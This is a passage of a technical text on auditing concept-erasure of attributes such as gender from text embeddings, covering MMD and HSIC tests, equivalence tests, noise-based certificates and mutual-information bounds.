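where d is the number of coordinates, counting only those of Z if C is binary. They prove that no test can achieve a better rate in many of the settings they study. An auditor who does not know s can run the test at several levels of detail and correct for multiple testing. The price is roughly that of reducing the sample from n to n/√(log n).

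To halve the smallest detectable distance, the auditor needs about 2^(2 + d/(2s)) times as many examples, where d is the number of coordinates and s measures how smooth the dependence is. With s = 2, this factor is about 5 for one coordinate, 23 for ten, and a 59-digit number for the 768 coordinates of BERT's full width. At that width, the factor falls to eight if s is 384, so the guarantee is useful only if the dependence is extremely smooth. A low intrinsic dimension would also help, if the erased vectors have one.

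The assumption cannot be confirmed from the data either, because tests miss the fine stripes it excludes. It is also least plausible for erasers trained against a smooth kernel, because the training removes the smooth part of the dependence first. Akbari and colleagues describe this risk in their own method, where an encoder that trains for too long before erasure begins may learn vectors so complex that the smooth functions behind HSIC no longer constrain them.

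### A small MMD does not bound the leakage

Suppose the auditor had unlimited data and could compute the population MMD exactly. A very small value would still say little about what a probe can recover. The striped example from the chapter on kernels shows this if we let the number of stripes vary. Give the classes densities proportional to

p(z)(1 + cos mz) and p(z)(1 − cos mz),

where p is the standard normal density. The best probe guesses class 0 wherever cos mz is positive. For m of 3 or more, the TV is the average of |cos mz|, which is 2/π ≈ 0.64. The best accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/π, or 82%, however fine the stripes are. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, however,

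MMD² ≈ (2/√3)·exp(−m²/3),

which falls towards zero very quickly as m grows.

| m | Best probe accuracy | MMD² | Examples per class for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 0.055 | about 60 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.0003 | about 8,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 500 trillion |

In every row, someone who knows where the stripes are needs about 20 examples in total to detect the dependence. Narrowing the kernel only moves the problem to larger m. With σ = 0.1, the test can detect the stripes when m = 10, but MMD² is below 10⁻²² when m = 100.

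*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) gives a similar example, comparing a smooth density with the same density plus a sine ripple. With 1,000 draws from each, the average estimate of MMD² fell towards zero as the ripple became finer, for both a Gaussian and a triangular kernel, which are both characteristic. The paper also proves, under fairly general conditions on the kernel, that different distributions can have an MMD as close to zero as we like while the average of some bounded function still differs clearly between them.

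There is an inequality between MMD and TV, but it runs in one direction only. If k(z, z) is at most 1, as it is for a Gaussian kernel, every feature vector φ(z) has a length of at most 1. The difference between the mean embeddings adds up these vectors, each weighted by the difference between the two densities at z. Its length cannot exceed the integral of the absolute difference between the densities, which is 2·TV. Therefore

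TV ≥ MMD/2.

*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* states the same bound without the factor of 2, because it defines total variation as twice the quantity used here. If the kernel is never negative, the bound improves to TV ≥ MMD/√2, since the MMD between any two distributions, even non-overlapping ones, is then at most √2.

In the running example with N(0,1) and N(0,4), the MMD is √0.094 ≈ 0.31. The first bound guarantees a TV of at least 0.15 and the second at least 0.22, while the true value is 0.32. For the stripes with m = 10, both lower bounds on TV are below 0.0000001, while the true value is 0.64. A large MMD proves that a good probe exists, but a small MMD doesn't show whether one exists, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

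Simai and colleagues report that erasure reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on the mention data. This is a cautious estimate, which compares the upper end of a 90% bootstrap interval for the erased vectors with the lower end for the original ones. But HSIC is proportional to the square of the MMD, so an 84-fold drop in HSIC is about a ninefold drop in the MMD. Probe accuracies suggest a still smaller change. In Akbari and colleagues' experiments, dialect accuracy on the original mention vectors starts at about 80%, which requires a TV of at least 0.60. After erasure by Simai and colleagues' method, the nearest-neighbour result requires a TV of at least 0.15. The ratio of these figures is four, far below 84, though it is only indicative because both are lower bounds from particular probes.

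### Wording the result

A non-rejection is a statement about one test on one sample, and an accurate report of it names the test, the sample and the dependence that the test could have found. The last part comes from positive controls. For the example in the previous section, with 2,000 examples per class and 768 independent coordinates, an auditor could write:

> A permutation test with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth did not reject independence at the 0.05 level on 4,000 new examples. In trials with planted dependence, the test detected a label 80% of the time at a total variation distance of 0.20 when the label was tied to the sign of one coordinate, and 0.40 when it was tied to the length of the vector. It rarely detected a label tied to the size of one coordinate, even when a probe could have predicted that label perfectly.

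This leaves little room for a reader to conclude that gender is gone. Several shorter versions would be wrong:

- "The erased representation is independent of gender." Liu and Gandy stress that a failure to reject gives no probabilistic guarantee that two distributions are equal, because low power can produce the same result.
- "The leakage is below a TV of 0.20." That figure applies to one kind of dependence, and a leak of exactly that kind and size would still escape one test in five.
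- "With p = 0.40, there is a 40% chance that the eraser worked." The p-value assumes independence, so it cannot also be the probability of independence.

A power calculation has to use a dependence chosen for reasons other than the observed HSIC value. Basing it on the observed value adds nothing, because a non-significant HSIC always yields a low estimated power.

A failure to reject can still rule out a gross failure of the eraser. Even with 1,000 tweets, the test always detected the dependence in the original BERT vectors, so it would almost certainly have rejected if the eraser had done nothing. The auditor can say that the eraser removed most of the dependence this kernel responds to. Further tests that are sensitive to other kinds of dependence increase the range of leaks the audit would probably have caught. To claim that the remaining dependence is small, the auditor needs a different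 procedure, such as an equivalence test or an eraser that adds a known amount of noise.

### Dependence that an attacker is unlikely to find

Someone defending an eraser could reply that absolute independence is unnecessary. Simai and colleagues say that detecting the dependence left by their method takes thousands of samples. A recipient of the vectors who has only a few hundred labelled examples may gain little from that dependence.

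The argument is partly right, because any successful attack can also be used as a test. Suppose an attacker trains a classifier on labelled examples and it reaches 55% accuracy. About 620 further examples would be enough to detect the leak 80% of the time. If no test could detect the dependence with a few thousand examples, no attacker could learn to exploit it well with that many either. This could be real protection for a label that is rare and expensive to obtain, such as an expert's marking of a chest tube on an X-ray.

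But the premise concerns every possible test, and the auditor has run only a few. An attacker may choose a better one. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the attacker would extract the fifteenth decimal place. For the stripes with m = 10, an attacker who knows where the stripes are needs about 20 examples in total, rather than 500 trillion per class.

An attacker who knows the eraser can sometimes recover information that new probes miss. Simai and colleagues tested several methods that push a language model's internal states from toxic towards non-toxic text, including MiMiC, an affine map that matches the means and covariances of the two classes. New probes predicted toxicity from the mapped states with 71.3% accuracy, about what the topic of the text alone allows (71.4%). When Simai and colleagues undid the map with its exact inverse before probing, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to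 the 86.8% for untouched states. Because the map is invertible, the vectors contained the same information in both cases. An auditor who tested only the released states could have concluded that they contained little information about toxicity beyond topic.

The attacker's sample may also be larger than the auditor expects. If the eraser is public, anyone with labelled texts can run them through it to produce as many labelled vectors as the texts allow. The Bias in Bios data alone would supply about 399,000. In the résumé case, the risk may come from a developer who trains a screening model on every application the company has received, rather than from an attacker. That model can pick up a weak trace of gender without anyone intending it to.

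Weak leaks also add up when a recipient holds several records from one person. Nearest neighbours classified 57.3% of single tweets correctly on the mention data. If a probe with that accuracy made independent errors across tweets, a majority vote over 51 tweets by the same writer would be right about 85% of the time. Errors are probably correlated within a writer, which would lower this figure, but an audit of single tweets does not measure the risk from combining records. An audit that relies on an attacker having too little data has to state how many labelled examples and how many records per person it assumes, and which attacks it has tried with them.

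## Testing whether the remaining dependence is small

An ordinary independence test passes an eraser unless it detects dependence, so an eraser is more likely to pass when the sample is small. An equivalence test passes an eraser only if there is enough evidence that the remaining dependence is small. The auditor first fixes an equivalence margin θ, the largest difference that counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the MMD between the two classes is at least θ. Rejecting it supports the claim that the MMD is smaller than θ, and the test's level limits how often the auditor makes that claim wrongly.

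Liu and Gandy trace the idea to drug trials, where a manufacturer has to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

### A bootstrap equivalence test for the MMD

Their test for two samples takes six steps:

1. Fix the eraser, the kernel, the level and the margin θ.
2. Compute the biased estimate of MMD² on held-out examples and take its square root, M.
3. The test statistic is T = θ − M, which is large when the classes look similar.
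4. Draw a new sample from each class's own examples, with replacement and of the same size. Compute the MMD between each new sample and the sample it came from, and add the two values.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The threshold η is the 95th percentile of the sums.
6. Declare equivalence if T exceeds η, which means that M + η is below θ.

If Wᵢ is the number of times that example i appears in the new sample, the squared MMD in step 4 is

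(1/n²) Σ (Wᵢ − 1)(Wⱼ − 1) k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The threshold works because the MMD is a distance and obeys the triangle inequality. Let P₀ and P₁ be the population distributions of the two classes, and P̂₀ and P̂₁ the samples. Then

MMD(P₀, P₁) ≤ MMD(P₀, P̂₀) + M + MMD(P̂₁, P₁).

If the true MMD is at least θ, then θ − M cannot exceed the sum of the two sampling errors. That sum exceeds its 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The inequality holds at every sample size, but the bootstrap only estimates the percentile. Liu and Gandy therefore prove only that the false-equivalence rate is at most 5% in the limit of large samples, for any fixed pair of distributions. They assume independent examples, so with grouped data the auditor should resample whole documents or patients.

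M + η is also an approximate upper 95% confidence limit for the MMD. Reporting it lets readers apply a margin of their own.

Liu and Gandy compare this test with one based on a normal approximation, which declares equivalence when the estimate of MMD² is more than 1.645 standard errors below θ². The normal test is more powerful, but it declares equivalence too often when the margin is small. The estimate of MMD² is approximately normal when the true MMD is well above zero. As the true MMD approaches zero, the estimate's distribution becomes that of a skewed sum of chi-square variables, and the usual formula can underestimate its variance.

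Liu and Gandy first compared N(0,1) with N(μ,1), using 200 observations and the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of the MMD for cases where one distribution has a known density. The normal version wrongly declared equivalence more than 5% of the time near the margin, most clearly at small margins, while the bootstrap version did not. The MMD versions behaved the same way. Liu and Gandy then compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s, each image a vector of 784 pixels. The normal version again declared equivalence too often, and the bootstrap version did not. They ran each experiment 100 times, so a measured error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

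### A margin set by the sample size

Liu and Gandy also propose a rule for choosing θ. The auditor picks a difference θ′ that the test should accept with a given power, and sets

θ = θ′ + η₀.₉₅ + η₀.₈₀,

where the last two terms are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the bootstrap sums. This guarantees about 80% power whenever the true MMD is at most θ′. In their experiments they set θ′ to zero, so that the test has the stated power when the classes are identical.

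For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and 1,000 examples per class, all drawn from N(0,1), the two percentiles are about 0.058 and 0.047, so the margin is about 0.105. The running example of N(0,1) and N(0,4) would fail because its MMD of 0.31 is well above the margin.

The percentiles shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the margin shrinks with them. The last column of the table illustrates each margin with an example in which class 0 is N(0,1) and class 1 is a wider normal distribution whose MMD from class 0 equals the margin.

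| Examples per class | Margin θ | Best probe accuracy at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.0105 | 50.6% |

With 100 examples per class, the margin is so wide that the running example falls inside it. The auditor collected more data between the rows, but the harm from leaking gender stayed the same. The rule is useful for planning because it gives the size of difference a sample can resolve, but it does not establish that a difference of that size is harmless. Liu and Gandy list a more intuitive interpretation of the margin as future work.

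When θ′ is zero, the rule also means that the equivalence test would pass almost the same erasers as an ordinary permutation test. The η₀.₉₅ in the margin cancels the threshold, so the test declares equivalence whenever M is below η₀.₈₀, which is 0.047 with 1,000 examples per class. The permutation test fails to reject independence when M is below about 0.049.

In high dimensions the rule is much more lenient. Suppose Z has 768 independent normal coordinates and the kernel uses the median bandwidth. With 1,000 examples per class, each sample is about 0.02 away from its own population in MMD, and adding these distances by the triangle inequality gives a margin of about 0.08. A difference in means would produce an MMD that large only if it let a probe reach 98% accuracy. If the best probe reached 70%, the equivalence test would almost always pass the eraser, and an ordinary permutation test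 would almost always reject independence. Both results would be correct, because the MMD is above zero but below 0.08.

An auditor who wants to make a claim about harm should first choose the margin based on the largest leak acceptable in the application, then collect enough data for η₀.₉₅ + η₀.₈₀ to fall within that margin. In the one-dimensional example, a margin of 0.033 requires about 10,000 examples per class.

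### From an MMD margin to probe accuracy

This way of choosing the margin requires converting probe accuracy into MMD, and the 52% in the table holds only for normal distributions with equal means. For the cosine stripes in the previous section, the MMD can be far below any of these margins while the best probe is right 82% of the time. Without further assumptions, no positive MMD margin rules out such a leak.

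Restricting the adversary is one way to get a bound. The MMD caps the difference between the class averages of any function with norm 1 in the kernel's function space, so for a function with norm B the difference is at most B times the MMD. Consider a probe that guesses class 1 with probability f(z), where f has norm B. With balanced classes, its accuracy is at most

1/2 + B·θ/2.

For θ = 0.105, the bound is 55% if B = 1, 76% if B = 5, and over 100% if B = 10.

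An auditor has no good way to know B for a probe that someone else will train. The Gaussian kernel's function space does not contain sharp cut-offs, such as the ideal probe's switch at ±1.36. It does contain smooth approximations to them, but the norm of these approximations grows as they become sharper. For the stripes with m = 10, a probe of this kind needs a norm of at least 8 million to be right 75% of the time.

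The alternative is to assume restrictions on the distribution. If the classes differed only in variance, or if their densities were very smooth, a small MMD could imply a small TV. But the auditor cannot confirm such an assumption from the data.

An auditor who knows which model will use the vectors can avoid the problem by testing that model's accuracy directly. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a fixed classifier predicts gender with less than 52% accuracy. If its true accuracy is 50%, about 3,900 balanced test examples give the equivalence test 80% power. This approach works for the résumé screener but not for the hospital, because the recipients of the hospital's vectors may train any classifier on them.

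### Leakage that no finite audit can find

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study a problem like the hospital's. They ask for a certificate that covers every classifier a recipient could use. For each classifier, they measure the difference between the two groups in how often it outputs 1. The largest difference over all classifiers is the TV, so a certificate is an upper bound on the TV. The auditor has n labelled examples and tries to build a classifier whose difference is as close to the TV as possible.

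They prove that this can fail completely if the encoder, the map from inputs to representations, is injective, meaning that different inputs always get different vectors. Their argument uses K equally common inputs, each given a fixed label by one fair coin flip. Every vector then determines its label, so the TV is 1 and a probe with the full list of inputs and labels is always right. But the auditor has only a 50% chance of guessing the label of an input missing from their sample. For a sample of size n, a new example is missing with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With a million inputs and a sample of 10,000, this is 99%, so the auditor's classifier is right at most about 50.5% of the time, averaged over the possible labellings.

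At least one labelling is as bad as the average, and increasing K brings the accuracy as close to 50% as we like. The bad labelling depends on the auditor and the sample size. No single distribution defeats every auditor, since an auditor who guessed the labels correctly would find the leak. Berrett and colleagues' theorem has the same structure but concerns weak dependence, whereas here the leak is total.

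LEACE is not injective because it projects out a direction. The argument still applies, since it requires only a deterministic map with many more possible outputs than the auditor has examples.

### Adding noise before release

Gitiaux and Rangwala address this by adding independent normal noise to every coordinate of the representation before releasing it. Each clean vector then becomes a distribution that overlaps with those of nearby vectors. A labelled example therefore gives information about a region instead of a single point, and patterns much finer than the scale of the noise are blurred.

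Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise and r the length of the longest clean vector divided by τ. Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor places a normal density with standard deviation τ at each clean vector, averages these densities within each class, and guesses the class with the higher average. On average over samples, the TV exceeds the difference that this classifier reveals by at most

2·exp(r²/2)·(n₀^(−1/2) + n₁^(−1/2)).

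The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound. Some constants in the paper's appendix do not match this formula, but a direct argument confirms it. The auditor's shortfall is at most the sum of the integrated errors in the two estimated densities. We can compare each noisy vector's density with that of pure noise and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the average error in class c is at most exp(r²/2)/√n_c. This gives half of the stated bound.

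The table below shows how the bound depends on r with 10,000 examples per class. The last two columns show the effects of the noise itself, which do not depend on an audit's results.

| r | Bound on the auditor's shortfall | Largest possible TV | Most information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.18 bits |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.9 bits |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.997 | 6.5 bits |

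Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at r = 3. Reducing the bound to 0.1 at this value of r would take about 13 million examples per class.

The bound limits only the leakage that the auditor misses, so the total leakage can be larger. Suppose r = 1 and the auditor's classifier has a long-run accuracy of 52%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.04 between the classes. Adding the bound of 0.07 gives a TV of about 0.11, so the best possible probe would be right about 55% of the time. Because 0.07 bounds an average, an audit of one sample also needs an allowance for sampling error.

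### The cost in utility

The last column of the table follows from an inequality that *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) uses to limit information. It implies that a noisy vector contains on average at most r²/2 nats about the input, where a nat is 1.44 bits. At r = 1, the limit is 0.72 bits about an entire biography or X-ray, while identifying one of 28 equally common occupations takes 4.8 bits.

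The loss is severe for wide representations. In 768 whitened coordinates, a typical vector has length √768 ≈ 28, so r = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 28 in coordinates whose own standard deviation is 1. A linear probe that predicted a balanced binary task label with 99% accuracy before the noise would reach only about 51% afterwards. An organisation could get a better trade-off by compressing the representation to the few coordinates that the task needs, but the representation would no longer be general-purpose.

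Gitiaux and Rangwala trained encoders with noise and compared them with two methods that train against an adversary, a network trained to predict the hidden attribute. After training, they gave new classifiers fresh vectors. The table shows the median difference between groups over 100 runs.

| Data | Method | Difference found by the auditor | Difference found by a new classifier | Reconstruction error |
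|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Swiss roll | adversary, L1 loss | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Swiss roll | noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Simple shapes | adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Simple shapes | adversary, L1 loss | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Simple shapes | noise | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The Swiss roll data consist of two spiral surfaces in three dimensions, one per group. The shapes data are small black-and-white images. Noise made the auditor's leakage figure much more reliable on both datasets, although the new classifiers still found somewhat more leakage than the auditor did. The noise also made reconstruction far worse on the Swiss roll.

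On census data, with τ at only 0.015, noise did not clearly worsen the trade-off between predicting income and hiding gender. At that τ, with 34,000 training examples, the theorem's bound falls below 1 only if every clean vector is shorter than about 0.04, even when the classes are balanced. The result is evidence that a little noise can help in practice, but the theorem's guarantee probably does not explain it.

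### Guarantees through mutual information

A second route to a certificate limits the mutual information between Z and C. Gupta and colleagues proved that this also limits the difference in outcomes that any downstream classifier can produce. A version of the result follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between information and TV. If I(Z; C) is the mutual information in nats and p the share of one class, then

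I(Z; C) ≥ 2p(1 − p)·TV².

For balanced classes, mutual information of at most 0.005 nats guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. Unlike a small MMD, a small mutual information rules out every strong probe, but it is hard to establish from data that the mutual information is small.

Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, built a training method around this step. The method trains an encoder on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute an upper confidence limit for a quantity that is never smaller than I(Z; C). If this limit is below the value that corresponds to the tolerated TV, the method returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns no solution. This is an equivalence test with its margin stated in mutual information. The method does not try a second encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would raise the error rate.

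The guarantee says that, with a chosen confidence such as 90%, no downstream classifier will exceed the tolerated difference between groups. It rests on several assumptions:

- The held-out examples are independent draws from the population that the encoder will serve.
- The quantity that the method estimates really is an upper bound on I(Z; C). Luo and colleagues rejected one candidate because it depends on an adversary that may be poorly trained. They also found that the estimator of Gupta and colleagues tends to understate the information, because it reuses samples that it treats as independent.
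- The confidence limit is valid. Luo and colleagues used a t-test, which is only approximate unless the estimates are normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this, but needs estimates that stay within known limits.
- The encoder adds random noise, and recipients get only the noisy vectors. If they can request several noisy versions of the same record, they can average the noise away.

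Luo and colleagues chose an upper bound that measures how much information Z contains about the whole input, including C. They can compute it because they know how the encoder adds noise. The bound is infinite for a deterministic eraser with continuous output, such as LEACE.

The limit on information is also very strict. On census data where about 67% of people belong to one gender, Luo and colleagues tolerated a difference of 0.2, for which their formula allows only 0.0044 nats. Pinsker's inequality would allow 0.018, so the formula accounts for about a factor of four. Most of the strictness, though, comes from limiting all information in order to limit information about gender. If all clean vectors had the same length, a limit of 0.0044 nats would require noise about 11 times that length, and such noise alone would keep the total variation distance below 0.08.

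The method returned an encoder in every run, and the income classifier trained on its vectors stayed within the limit. But the difference between groups was close to zero, and the predictions were relatively poor. The test was also not very demanding, since an ordinary autoencoder with no fairness constraint exceeded the limit in more than 10% of runs only when it had less than 65% of the training data.

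Luo and colleagues call the constraint overly conservative and propose a looser one, which they tune on the training data. For a tolerated difference of 0.08, it allows 0.32 nats, half the information in the gender label, instead of about 0.0007. Pinsker's inequality would then permit a TV of up to 0.85. The encoders usually kept the difference below 0.08 for the classifiers tested, and predicted income better than other methods that met the same target. However, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

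*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that bases its guarantee on an optimised adversary. Across three datasets, the method consistently kept unfairness within bounds for a range of downstream models and tasks. An auditor who relies on such a guarantee needs evidence that the adversary is close to the strongest possible, and Gitiaux and Rangwala's coin-flip labels show that good performance against a trained adversary is not enough evidence of this by itself.
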